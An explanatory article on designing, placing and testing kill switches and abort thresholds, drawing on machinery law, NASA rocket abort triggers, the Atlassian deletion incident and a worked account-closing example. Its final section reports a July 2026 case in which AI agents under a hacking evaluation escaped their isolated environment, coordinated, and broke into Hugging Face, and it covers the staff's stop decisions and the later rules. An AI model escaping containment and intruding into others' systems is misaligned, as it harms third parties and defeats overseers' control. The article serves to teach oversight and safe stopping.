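# Kill switches and abort thresholds for automated systems: how they are designed, placed and tested

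## What a kill switch and an abort threshold are

A kill switch is any means of halting an automated process outside its normal way of finishing, whether a person or a machine triggers it. It can be the red button on a lathe or a few lines of code that cut off a database script. An abort threshold is the value of a measured quantity, such as pressure, temperature, trading losses or the number of deleted records, at which the process has to stop. Engineers call it a trip when reaching such a threshold triggers the stop.

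A company might run a job every night to close dormant customer accounts, meaning those that nobody has logged in to for two years. On most nights it closes about 300. One night, after a software update, the job checks when customers in one small region opened their accounts instead of when they last used them. It begins to close the accounts of people who logged in the day before. Nothing crashes, and the job's log looks normal except that it shows more closures than usual.

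### The four parts of a stop

To halt that job before morning, the company needs four things. The first is a signal, in this case the number of accounts closed so far tonight. The second is a rule for when to stop, such as "stop above 500", where 500 is the abort threshold. The third is a way to stop the job, such as ending the program or withdrawing its permission to write to the customer database. The fourth is a safe state, the condition in which the stopped system can do no further harm.

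People forget the safe state most easily, because "stopped" sounds safe. Suppose a second job erases the data of closed accounts an hour later. Halting the first job doesn't protect the customers it has already affected, so the safe state must also include halting the second job. Machines have the same problem. The European Commission notes in its guide to the EU's Machinery Directive that some components may need power even after the machine has come to rest, so that nothing falls, and that cooling systems or dust extractors may have to keep running throughout.

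ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, similarly divides the equipment into input, processing and output elements, which correspond to the signal, the rule and the means of stopping. Its equivalent of the safe state is a requirement that the dangerous movement end without creating additional hazards and without anyone having to step in again.

The parts need not be electronic. *Killswitch Protocols*, by Alston, Killian and David, describes the first nuclear kill switch as a man with an axe, standing beside a rope that held up a control rod. If the reaction began to run away, he was to cut the rope so that the rod would drop into the reactor and stop the reaction. The man supplied the rule, the axe and gravity were the means, and the safe state was a reactor with the rod in it.

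### Manual stops, automatic stops and ordinary shutdown

A manual emergency stop relies on a person to decide when to stop the system. ISO defines it as a function triggered by a single human action, and requires that the operator not have to consider the effects before pressing the button. The designer therefore has to consider them in advance. If the night operator of the account job suspects that killing it halfway will corrupt the database, she will want to ask somebody first, and the job will keep closing accounts in the meantime.

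An automatic abort doesn't need anyone present. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Directive in January 2027, requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if the driver loses control, if the system detects a fault in one of its safety-related parts, or if a validation signal fails to arrive within a set time. A regular signal whose absence triggers a stop is called a heartbeat. Alston and colleagues place kill switches on a range from pure automation to a democratic referendum, with a switch that only a chief executive can use somewhere in between. They think full automation suits some systems, such as electrical circuits, much better than others.

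An automatic stop can act faster than a person, but it responds only to quantities that someone thought to measure. A person can also respond to an odd noise or a call from a customer whose account has disappeared. Many systems therefore have both automatic and manual stops.

A kill switch and an abort threshold both differ from an ordinary shutdown. The account job normally finishes when it reaches the end of its list, and it can probably also stop early in an orderly way, by finishing the current account, writing the log and quitting. The Machinery Regulation likewise requires a normal stop, which brings the machine safely to rest and then cuts the energy to its moving parts. It also allows an "operational" stop that leaves the energy on for an easier restart, as long as the machine is monitored to make sure it stays at rest. An emergency stop is useful mainly because it is faster than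 the normal stop or takes some special measure that the normal stop does not. Some emergency stops cut the power at once and others brake first. The law does not require an emergency stop where it would bring no such benefit. The Commission's guide exempts machines on which an emergency stop could not be significantly quicker than the normal stop without adding new risks, and the UK Government's *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* (1998) lets employers do without one where the nature of the hazards and the time the equipment takes to stop make it unnecessary.

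Preventive controls are also distinct from kill switches and abort thresholds, because they act before there is anything to halt. For the account job, one example would be a database rule that blocks the closure of any account with a login in the past two years, even if the job requests it. Another would be a trial run on a copy of the data.

An incident at the software company Atlassian shows how much depends on these controls. On 5 April 2022, a script meant to remove a single app from customer sites instead deleted 883 entire sites, belonging to 775 customers. According to the company's review of the incident, the deletion interface accepted identifiers for both apps and whole sites, and gave no warning about which it was about to delete. Colleagues had reviewed the script beforehand, but they looked only at which function it called and how. They did not check what the identifiers referred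 to, which would have prevented the deletions.

### Why the emergency stop is only a backup

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers first to design the hazard out or reduce it, then to protect people against the remaining risk, and then to tell users what the protection does not cover. An emergency stop cannot replace any of these steps. The Regulation describes it as a backup to other safeguards, and ISO says that designers shall not use it as a substitute for them.

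The reason, according to the Commission's guide, is that the emergency stop "does not itself provide protection". A guard over a blade keeps hands away whether or not anyone is paying attention, but an emergency stop does nothing until somebody has noticed the danger, understood it and reached the button, and by then a hand may already be under the blade. Manufacturing AUTOMATION, a trade magazine, concludes that an emergency stop cannot count as a risk control measure for operators or bystanders because it is not automatic. The Commission's guide does grant that pressing the button promptly can keep a dangerous situation from becoming an accident, or at least make the accident less severe.

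This rule does not apply to every kill switch, however. An interlocking guard, such as a door that gives a stop command whenever it is open, is an automatic stop, but the Regulation classes it with the guards, as primary protection. That classification makes sense because the door opens before a hand can reach the blade, and nobody has to notice the danger for the machine to stop.

An abort threshold on closed accounts is weaker protection than the door, because it trips only after the job has closed 500 accounts, some of which may belong to active customers. In the account job, the database rule is therefore the main protection. The threshold limits the damage if that rule fails or nobody wrote it, and the operator's button is the last resort for problems that neither covers.

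### False trips, missed trips and demands

A stop can go off when nothing is wrong, which is called a false trip, or fail to halt the process when something is wrong, which is called a missed trip. Engineers call an occasion when a stop is needed a demand. The night of the wrong dates is a demand whether or not the stop works.

The company now has to choose a threshold. On an ordinary night, the job closes about 300 accounts. At the end of each quarter, a large batch of old trial accounts becomes dormant at once, and the job correctly closes 900. On the night of the wrong dates, it closes 700, the usual 300 plus 400 that belong to active customers.

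A threshold of 500 stops the faulty run, but only after 500 closures. It also halts every quarter-end run, which is a false trip. Raising the threshold to 1,000 lets the quarter-end runs finish, but it also lets the faulty run finish, and 400 customers are locked out. Any threshold low enough to stop the faulty run would also stop the busiest healthy run, because the faulty run produces fewer closures.

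Healthy and faulty behaviour usually overlap on the measured quantity, so moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. A better signal can reduce both. If the company counted closed accounts whose owners had logged in during the past month, using the login records instead of the date field the job relies on, the count would be close to zero for the quarter-end run and up to 400 for the faulty run. A threshold of 50 would then separate the two.

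A missed trip does more harm than a false one. In this example, a false trip leaves some dormant accounts open for another day and takes up an hour of somebody's morning, while a missed trip shuts out paying customers. On that basis alone, the company should tolerate many false trips. However, the job rarely goes badly wrong. If it does so once in two years, a threshold of 500 produces eight false trips for every real one, and the staff who clear them up will come to see the stop as a nuisance.

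The security company Check Point has the same worry about AI agents, programs built on AI models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Stopping an agent also stops its useful work, perhaps halfway through a software migration, and Check Point warns that users may work around protections that interrupt too readily, as ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports. Check Point sells an alternative, so it has an interest in saying this, but the concern is reasonable.

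### The time condition

A stop may have all four parts and a sensible threshold and still be useless, because it comes too late. Detection, decision and stopping together must take less time than the fault needs to do harm:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ runs from the start of the fault to the point where the damage exceeds what the owner can accept.

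The Atlassian deletions provide real numbers for most of this. The script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes, from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC, or about 38 a minute if it kept an even pace. If the company could have tolerated losing 100 sites, $t_{\text{harm}}$ was about 2.6 minutes, or 156 seconds.

No alert went off, because the script used a standard deletion workflow, according to *The Story of Atlassians 13 Day Outage* (2023), a personal blog. The first sign of trouble was a customer's support ticket, eight minutes after the start. By then, detection alone had used up three times the allowance, and roughly 300 sites were gone. Atlassian says it confirmed the incident at 08:17, 16 minutes after the last deletion, so an emergency stop button pressed at that point would not have saved any sites.

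By comparison, an automatic check that runs once a minute would detect the fault within 60 seconds at worst. The decision would take almost no time, and cutting off the script might take, say, 10 seconds. The total of 70 seconds is well under the 156 seconds, and about 45 sites would be lost. This assumes that the check could distinguish a wrong deletion from a right one, but the information needed to do that was missing that morning.

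The answer also depends heavily on how much damage the owner will accept. If losing even a second site is too much, $t_{\text{harm}}$ shrinks to about 1.5 seconds, the interval between deletions, and a check that runs once a minute is too slow. The company then has to prevent the fault because it cannot interrupt it in time. Machinery designers face the same problem when a blade takes time to stop. According to the Commission's guide, if a person could open the guard and reach the blade while it is still moving, a stop command on opening is not enough, and the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed.

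AI agents made kill switches and abort thresholds a pressing concern in 2026 because they act faster than a person can follow, can run many at a time, and work through other people's systems. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another company's system, where stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got out of its test environment and into another company's systems.

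## Choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold

The company with the account job had one obvious number to watch. A rocket produces many more readings and can fail in thousands of ways, so its designers must choose which signals should trigger a stop before they set thresholds. NASA and its contractors have published detailed accounts of how they made that choice for the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket NASA built to send astronauts towards the Moon. The real failure rates are too sensitive to publish, so the worked examples in these papers use invented figures, sometimes mixed with figures from open literature.

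### Abort triggers and the crews they save

On the SLS rocket, an abort trigger detects a failure that threatens the crew and recommends that their capsule abort. Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson explain in *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection* that the rocket can only recommend an abort. If the danger is immediate, software in the capsule starts the abort automatically, and the capsule pulls away from the rocket and returns to Earth. If the rocket is flying steadily but will not reach orbit, the crew gets a warning and can choose when to leave.

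NASA could not afford to monitor every possible failure, so it needed a way to compare candidate triggers. Lo and colleagues measured each by its "LOC Benefit", where LOC stands for loss of crew. This is the probability, per mission, that the trigger saves a crew who would otherwise have died. It is a product of four numbers:

$$\text{benefit} = P(\text{failure}) \times \text{share seen first} \times (1 - \text{miss rate}) \times \text{share of crews who survive the abort}$$

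Their worked example, in which all the data are fictitious, takes a failure that occurs once in 100,000 flights. Two main triggers, A and B, are the first to see 80% and 20% of these failures, and each misses 5% of its share. A backup trigger watches for whatever they miss, and itself misses 1%. The crew survives 90% of the aborts that A starts, 40% of those that B starts and only 10% of those that the backup starts, because the later triggers leave less time to get away. For every 1,000 such failures, the result is:

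| Trigger | Failures it could detect | Failures detected | Crews saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 760 | 684 |
| B | 200 | 190 | 76 |
| Backup | 50 | 49.5 | 5 |
| Total | | 999.5 | 765 |

Multiplying 765 in 1,000 by the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a benefit of 7.65 × 10⁻⁶ per mission. The triggers miss only one failure in 2,000, but almost a quarter of the crews die. Nearly all of these deaths follow a correct detection that came too late. On these figures, triggering earlier could save up to 235 more crews in 1,000, whereas making the trigger more sensitive would save almost none.

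Any trigger may also trip on a healthy rocket. That loses the mission and puts the crew through an abort in which the escape motor might not fire or the parachutes might not open. Lo and colleagues subtract this added risk to the crew from the trigger's benefit.

A trigger's value also depends on which others are already installed. In the example, A gets credit for saving 684 crews. If the backup could detect all the failures that A detects first, removing A would lose only about 609 crews, because the backup would save some of the 684. The ideal method would therefore add triggers one at a time, recalculate after each addition, and stop when the next one would save too few crews to justify its false trips. NASA did not do this for the SLS because it was too complex for the schedule. Instead, it gave full credit for each failure to the trigger that would detect it first, which Lo and colleagues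 consider accurate for the full set of triggers but somewhat misleading for any single one. They also warn that the uncertainties are large and that the calculations ultimately rest on engineers' judgment.

### Measuring the cause or the effect

A stuck valve can raise the pressure in a fuel tank until the tank bursts and the rocket tumbles. Designers can put an abort trigger at any point in that chain. Dawson and Mosley's *Commercial Crew Abort System Design Evolution and Validation* describes how United Launch Alliance made this choice for its Atlas V rocket.

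An abort system has more time to act if it triggers on the cause of a failure instead of waiting for its effects. The Atlas V monitors the pump speeds of its first-stage engine because some faults show up in the pumps before the engine breaks apart. Even milliseconds of extra warning can determine whether the crew survives.

However, nobody can list every cause, and Dawson and Mosley note that a rocket with a sensor on every line, fitting and mechanism would be too heavy to fly. Triggers on causes also tend to trip falsely, because a component can behave oddly without endangering anyone. A high temperature reading may mean a fire or a failed sensor.

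A trigger that detects the effect of a failure doesn't need to identify the cause. Hanson, Hill and Beard's *Launch Vehicle Abort Analysis for Failures Leading to Loss of Control* used two such measurements for Ares I, a NASA rocket cancelled in 2010. These were how fast the rocket was turning and the angle between its actual and commanded directions. If the rocket turns faster than it would in any healthy flight, something must have failed, and engineers can find out what after the crew is safe. A jammed steering actuator, a hole burnt through a booster and a software error can all cause the same excessive turning, so effect triggers also catch failures that nobody foresaw.

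Triggers that detect a failure by its effects can catch many kinds of failure, but they react later, because the failure has already spread by the time those effects appear. Sometimes they are the only option. United Launch Alliance does not monitor the solid boosters of the Atlas V directly, because no reliable measurement would give enough warning. If a booster fails, the trigger responds to the change in the rocket's acceleration or rotation.

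The Saturn V Moon rocket relied on a few effect triggers, chiefly excessive turning and the loss of two first-stage engines. When lightning struck Apollo 12 twice during ascent, its electrical systems showed many faults, but the rocket kept pointing the right way and no automatic abort followed. Triggers on electrical faults could easily have ended a mission that went on to land on the Moon. The Atlas V uses both types of trigger, which seems sensible because their weaknesses are so different.

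The same choice applies to the account job. A cause trigger could check whether a software update had changed the date field that the job reads. It would stop the faulty run before any account was closed, but it would miss any other bug. Counting closures of recently active accounts would catch nearly any bug that harms active customers, but only after it had harmed a few.

### Setting a threshold from healthy runs

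When healthy and failed behaviour overlap heavily, Lo and colleagues advise monitoring a different quantity or adding a second one. In other cases, moving the threshold mainly changes when the stop trips. A rocket that has lost control turns faster and faster, so it eventually crosses almost any threshold. Hanson and colleagues conclude that the main trade-off for these triggers is between false trips and the crew's chance of escaping in time.

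The team wanted at most one false abort in a million flights. To choose the threshold, they simulated 2,000 healthy flights with varying winds, engine performance and other conditions, and recorded how fast the rocket turned at each altitude. They had to extrapolate from these results because 2,000 flights are too few to measure a one-in-a-million rate directly.

They first assumed that the turning rates followed a bell curve. When they reran the simulation, changing only the random numbers, some healthy flights tripped the stop. Extreme values were much more common than a bell curve predicts. In one set of 2,000 flights, one reading was about six standard deviations from the mean, which should happen roughly once in a billion readings on a bell curve.

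The team then fitted a curve to the most extreme 5% of the data alone, a technique that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods. In the simple version they adopted, the threshold is

$$x^* = u + \sigma \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

where $u$ is the value that 95% of healthy flights stay below, $\sigma$ describes how far the remaining 5% spread beyond it, and $p$ is the permitted probability of a false trip.

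A false trip can also happen at many points in a flight, because the turning rate keeps changing as the rocket climbs. If readings more than 2,000 feet apart are roughly independent, a climb of 200,000 feet gives 100 separate opportunities for a false trip. Keeping the probability for the whole flight to one in a million therefore requires a probability of no more than one in 100 million for each opportunity.

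A few simulated flights still exceeded the fitted curve, so the engineers added a margin based on judgment and a further allowance for strong gusts. One in a million is therefore a design target, and nobody has measured the actual rate. Whether the thresholds meet that target also depends on how well the simulation matches the real rocket, so Hanson and colleagues want test flights to check the model before anyone relies on the thresholds.

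The final threshold varies with altitude, because a limit suited to the roughest part of the climb would delay an abort everywhere else. According to the *Artemis II Inertial Sensor Failure & Abort Condition Study*, later SLS work also identified the phases of flight in which a failed motion sensor could lead to the loss of the mission or the crew.

The account job could use the same idea. No single threshold separated the faulty run of 700 closures from the healthy quarter-end run of 900. Thresholds of 500 on ordinary nights and 1,000 at quarter-end would separate them. They would also catch the fault if it occurred at quarter-end, when 400 wrong closures would bring the total to 1,300.

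A threshold can also combine two measurements. A rocket might be turning fairly fast and pointing somewhat off course, with neither value alarming by itself. Hanson and colleagues drew an ellipse around the healthy combinations of the two values and triggered the stop when a combination fell outside it. This method can detect slowly developing failures sooner, but they used it only in the part of the flight where the healthy data formed a suitable shape.

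### When stopping is worth the cost

A threshold implies a judgment about how much a false trip matters compared with a missed one. To make that judgment explicit, let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the loss from stopping a healthy run, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the loss from letting a faulty run continue, and $p$ the probability, given the current reading, that the run is faulty.

Stopping wastes money only if the run is healthy, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Continuing does harm only if the run is faulty, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Stopping is cheaper when $p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, which rearranges to

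$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a needless stop costs $20,000 and a missed fault costs $2 million, the operator should stop a run when the probability of a fault exceeds 20,000 / 2,020,000, or about 1%. This means stopping even a run that has a 98% chance of being healthy.

This assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share $e$, as with the late rocket aborts, $e\,C_{\text{miss}}$ replaces $C_{\text{miss}}$ in the formula. If stopping prevents half the damage, the threshold probability is about 2%.

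The rule can justify a stop even if most of its trips are false alarms. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 has a fault, and the detector trips on 99% of faulty runs and 1% of healthy ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are faulty, and 99 of those trip the stop. Of the 99,900 healthy runs, 999 also trip it. So 999 of the 1,098 trips, or about 91%, are false alarms.

A detector that is right 99% of the time on both healthy and faulty runs produces mostly false trips, because healthy runs are so much more common. Even so, the chance of a real fault after a trip is 9%, nine times the 1% needed to justify stopping. Stopping at every trip costs about $20 million in needless stops plus $2 million for the one fault the detector misses, compared with $200 million for ignoring every trip.

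With the same detector and costs, stopping on every trip is no longer worthwhile if fewer than about 1 run in 9,900 is faulty. The fault rate is often the least certain number, so it helps to check how far it could fall before the decision changes.

The costs also determine the best threshold, which is the reading at which $p$, the probability that the run is faulty, reaches 1%. If 1 run in 1,000 is faulty, that reading is about ten times as common in faulty runs as in healthy ones.

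$C_{\text{false}}$ should include more than the lost hours of work, because operators may disable a stop after too many false trips, and traders may sell faster as a market nears a trading halt. Lo and colleagues say that a flight of the SLS rocket may cost up to a billion dollars and that one needless abort could endanger the whole programme. Dawson and Mosley class an inadvertent abort as catastrophic for the crew. NASA has therefore avoided thresholds that favour crew safety so strongly that they would cause many false aborts, although Lo and colleagues say the right balance is still debated.

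### Waiting for several readings in a row

A simple way to avoid false trips is to require the reading to stay beyond the threshold for a set time or number of readings, known as persistence. Suppose noise pushes 1 healthy reading in 100 over the limit, and a sensor takes 100 readings a second during a ten-minute flight. A stop that responds to any single reading would produce about 600 false alarms. If it needs three readings in a row and the noise in each is independent, the expected number falls to about 0.06 per flight. With five in a row, it falls to about one false alarm per 170,000 flights.

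Taking five readings instead of one adds only 40 milliseconds here. In the Atlassian deletions, where 100 sites were gone within about 156 seconds, the same method could have triggered the stop too late. A check that ran once a minute and needed three bad results would take up to 180 seconds to trigger a stop. Checking every ten seconds would reduce that to 30 seconds.

Successive readings are also rarely independent. A gust of wind lasts much longer than 40 milliseconds and can push every reading over the limit for as long as it blows. The waiting period has to outlast such ordinary disturbances and still leave time to stop.

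Smoothing the data is another way to suppress noise, but it also causes delay. Hanson and colleagues compared readings taken before and after the flight-control filter. The unfiltered readings had higher peaks, so they needed a higher threshold to keep the false-abort rate the same. Using them still led to more successful aborts because the failure appeared in them sooner.

### Checking for bad sensors

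A persistence requirement does not protect against a stuck sensor, which can give the same wrong reading for the whole flight. *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, by Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, examines this problem for a trigger that detects low tank pressure. Four sensors measure the pressure, and each of three flight computers averages their readings. A healthy tank is at 40 pounds per square inch (psi), and the abort threshold is 25 psi.

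If one sensor fails and reads zero, the average falls to 30 psi, which doesn't trigger an abort. If two fail this way, it falls to 20 psi and the system recommends aborting a healthy rocket. If the tank really has dropped to 20 psi but one sensor sticks at its maximum of 60, the average is 30 psi and the trigger misses the failure. A single bad sensor can therefore hide a real failure, although it takes two to cause a false abort. Using a middle value instead of the average, which the paper mentions as an alternative, would have given 20 psi and caught the failure.

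The engineers responded by discarding readings close to zero or full scale before averaging. This check adds software that can itself fail, but even allowing for that, it reduced the estimated probability of a false trip by 10.7% and of a missed trip by 10.3%.

To obtain those estimates, Melcher and colleagues listed the ways each component could fail and sorted them by their effect on the reading. Some failures send the reading to zero and some to full scale, but many leave it somewhere in between, where the consequences are hard to predict without extensive simulation. They deliberately overstated the risk by counting all the in-between failures as zeros when calculating false trips and as full-scale readings when calculating missed trips. They then calculated the totals for a ten-minute flight using a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can combine to cause an unwanted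 event.

Without the sensor check, the probability of a false trip was 5.66 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1.8 million flights. If the pressure was too low, the probability of a missed trip was 3.73 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 2.7 million. The data were partly fictitious and partly from open literature, so these figures do not describe the SLS. The method saves work because a trigger that meets its requirements even on pessimistic figures needs no detailed simulation.

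The missed-trip figure is not a true upper limit for plain averaging when the pressure is only moderately below the threshold. The fault tree counts the sensors as working if two of the four work, but one sensor stuck at full scale can raise the average enough to hide a real pressure loss. At the paper's failure rates, the chance that at least one of the four sticks this way is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than 50 times the supposed limit. The sensor check, or using a middle value instead of the average, would remove most of this problem.

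A sensor may also send nothing. Some SLS triggers use lost communication with an important component as a reason to abort, because the rocket will lose control without it and because an explosion may have destroyed the component. This applies the heartbeat principle to the equipment that the stop relies on.

### Voting between channels

A more general protection is to use several channels, each made up of a sensor and the equipment that turns its reading into a vote to stop. Designers then choose how many votes are needed to stop the process. In a one-of-two arrangement, either channel can stop it. Two-of-two requires both channels to vote to stop, and two-of-three requires any two of the three.

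Suppose that each channel misses 1% of real faults and trips falsely on 1% of healthy runs, independently of the others. A one-of-two system, which trips if either channel does, misses a fault with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, and trips falsely with probability 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. A two-of-two system, which trips only if both channels do, misses 1.99% of faults and trips falsely on 0.01% of healthy runs. A two-of-three system, which trips if at least two channels do, misses a fault or trips falsely only when at least two channels make that error together. The probability of each error is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

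The last column of the table uses the earlier costs of $20,000 and $2 million and a fault rate of 1 in 1,000. With no stop, the average cost would be $2,000 per run.

| Arrangement | Missed trips | False trips | Expected cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | $220 |
| One-of-two | 0.01% | 1.99% | $398 |
| Two-of-two | 1.99% | 0.01% | $42 |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% | $7 |

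One-of-two catches by far the most faults, but it costs more than a single channel because faults are so rare that its extra false trips cost more than its extra detections save. A missed fault would have to cost about $20 million before one-of-two became cheaper than two-of-two. Two-of-three catches more faults than a single channel and has fewer false trips, which makes it attractive when a third channel is affordable.

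SLS abort triggers generally need a "detection" and a "confirmation" from separate measurements, and the Atlas V also needs more than one measurement to agree before an abort.

### Failure causes that the channels share

The figures in the table depend on the channels failing independently, but real channels often share a power supply, a software version or an installer who made the same wiring mistake on all of them.

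Suppose a tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects all channels at once, so that they all fail together 0.1% of the time. The missed-trip rate of one-of-two rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. For two-of-three, both error rates rise from 0.03% to about 0.12%. Adding more identical channels cannot bring the missed-trip rate below 0.1%. If the channels share all their causes of error, three are no better than one, as would happen if the company with the account job ran three copies of a monitor that all read the same wrong date field.

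In the tank-pressure example, Melcher and colleagues found that all the leading risks were shared failures, while independent component failures were negligible. Shared hardware faults in the flight computers made up about three quarters of the false-trip probability. The sensor check helped so little because it could do nothing about faults in the computers.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Fussell and Rahaman (2018) compared several arrangements for a crewed rocket, using notional figures they considered realistic. Their "independent check" adds a sensor for a different quantity, such as temperature alongside pressure.

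| Arrangement | Fails to abort | Aborts needlessly | Either failure, including software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| Two sensors, either can abort | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| Three-of-four vote | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 5.6 million | 1 in 310,000 |
| Independent check | Under 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 190,000 |

If two sensors were fully independent, the chance that both would fail to detect the danger would be about 1 in 14 billion. Shared causes of failure raise that chance to 1 in 1.7 million. Measuring a different quantity removes most of this added risk, because a temperature sensor and a pressure sensor are less likely to fail for the same reason. In this example, it also causes more needless aborts, since any one of the three sensors can trigger an abort by reading high.

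Fussell and Rahaman prefer voting because it reduces both kinds of error. But the extra logic adds risk of its own, and in the three-of-four arrangement, software accounts for more than half of the remaining risk.

The totals count a missed abort and a needless one equally, which may make the second sensor look better than it is. A sensor that cannot detect danger does harm only on a flight in danger, while a needless abort can spoil any flight. If 1 flight in 100 needed an abort, the second sensor would prevent about 8 missed aborts in 100 million flights and cause about 154 needless ones. It would be worth having only if a missed abort did at least 20 times as much harm as a needless one.

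## Who gives the order to stop

When a reading crosses its threshold, a person or a program still has to act on it. On an SLS flight, sometimes the software acts and sometimes the crew does. The company with the account job has a similar choice between software and an engineer, who may be asleep when the number of wrongly closed accounts passes the limit.

### Four arrangements

A stop can be triggered by a person, as with the red button on a lathe, or by a machine, as with a circuit breaker. A machine can also raise an alert and wait for a person to confirm the stop, or announce a stop and carry it out unless a person objects in time.

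Suppose the faulty account job closes the accounts of its 400 active customers at two a minute, and an alarm goes off after the first 50. The engineer on call usually answers within ten minutes and always judges correctly. One night in ten, her phone is on silent and she doesn't see the alarm until morning. If the company sets the job to stop unless she objects, she has 15 minutes to object.

| Arrangement | Customers locked out if she answers | Customers locked out if nobody answers | Does a false alarm stop a healthy run? |
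|---|---|---|---|
| A person orders the stop | Depends on when she notices | 400 | No, as there is no alarm |
| A machine orders it | 50 | 50 | Always |
| A machine alerts, a person confirms | 70 | 400 | No |
| A machine stops unless a person objects | 70 | 80 | Only if nobody answers |

If the job needs her confirmation to stop, a faulty run locks out 103 customers on average. If it stops unless she objects, the average falls to 71, but one false alarm in ten halts a healthy run. Stopping at once limits the damage to 50 customers, but every false alarm then halts a healthy run. The company could also pause the job while it waits for her answer, which would still limit the damage to 50 customers and let her resume a healthy run within minutes. That works if a pause causes little disruption and the job can pick up where it left off.

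### What silence should mean

Waiting for confirmation before stopping and stopping unless someone objects lead to different results only when nobody answers. The rule for setting thresholds can determine what should happen then. In the earlier example, stopping was worthwhile above a 1% chance of a fault, and the chance after a trip was 9%. If nobody has looked into the alarm, the chance is still 9%, so the process should stop.

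An unanswered alert can even be a sign of trouble. A network failure may both corrupt the job and block the alert to the engineer's phone, or she may be busy with six other alarms with the same cause. If alerts go unanswered five times as often when the fault is real, an unanswered alert raises the chance of a fault from 9% to about 33%.

Letting the process continue is the better default when stopping is dangerous. A hospital ventilator should not switch itself off because a nurse was slow to answer an alarm. Such a system needs either a fallback that keeps the patient breathing or enough staff that somebody always answers.

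A deadline doesn't help much if objecting to the stop is too easy. An engineer woken at three in the morning can tap "ignore" and go back to sleep. The company could require her to give a reason for letting the job continue, such as a check of ten closed accounts that found no recent logins, but still let her stop it without one.

### Heartbeats and dead man's switches

A dead man's switch stops a machine unless a person keeps doing something. For example, a train driver holds down a pedal, and the train brakes if she lets go, so it stops even if she faints and nobody else notices.

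A pedal that stops a train when released works only if a driver in trouble lets go of it. A driver who slumps forward may keep pressing it, so many trains also require the driver to respond to a light or buzzer at intervals. Some handheld controls for industrial robots have a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard, because a frightened person may clench their hand.

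A heartbeat applies the same principle to machines. The program that checks the account job could send it a signal every ten seconds, and the job would stop if the signals no longer arrived. The job would therefore stop even if a crash, a cut cable or a power failure prevented the checking program from sending a stop order.

Signals also get lost for harmless reasons. If 1 in 1,000 goes missing, a job that runs all day and stops at the first missing signal will have about nine false trips a day. If it waits for three missing signals in a row, and the losses are independent, it will have about one every 300 years, but the job can then keep running for up to 30 seconds after the last signal. As with sensor readings, real losses often come in clusters, so the wait may have to be longer.

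A heartbeat shows only that the code sending it is still running. If that code is separate from the checks, the signals may continue after the checks have frozen. It is safer to send each signal only after a completed check, so that the job loses its permission to continue if the checks stop.

### OpenAI's stop decisions in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's later technical report shows when its staff could have stopped the tests and what they decided.

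| Date | What responders had in front of them | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which they traced to a hacking evaluation | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | Evidence that someone had taken over an internal service | Took the service offline |
| 7 July | A rebuilt service with new restrictions | Resumed the evaluations |
| 19 July | A new alert, at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
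| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face breach | Blocked the evaluation from running at all |

The breach took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says it took its first containment measures on 20 July, although its timeline shows responders stopping runs on the evening of 19 July.

On 27 June the detector worked, and the people who answered correctly identified the source of the activity, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Requiring a person to confirm a stop can fail in this way even when somebody responds promptly, because people can easily treat an explanation for an alarm as a reason to ignore it.

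Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the breach, because when OpenAI took the compromised service down eight days later, the agents got out through a different weakness. The decision to resume on 7 July, four days before the breach began, probably mattered more. By then, responders had seen signs of how the agents were working together, but OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand how important those signs were. A longer pause might have given them time to work this out, which is one reason to set conditions for restarting as well as for stopping.

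On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. OpenAI did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the activity, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Whoever orders a stop needs a complete list of what is running. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task, and plans to specify who may pause or end an activity and who may approve restarting it.

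### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI then changed its rules so that responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Forlini (2026) reported the rule on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

The new rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June, when responders confirmed that the activity was real and judged that it could continue. They must now pause unless they can prove that the alarm was false.

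OpenAI requires the monitoring behind these alerts for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

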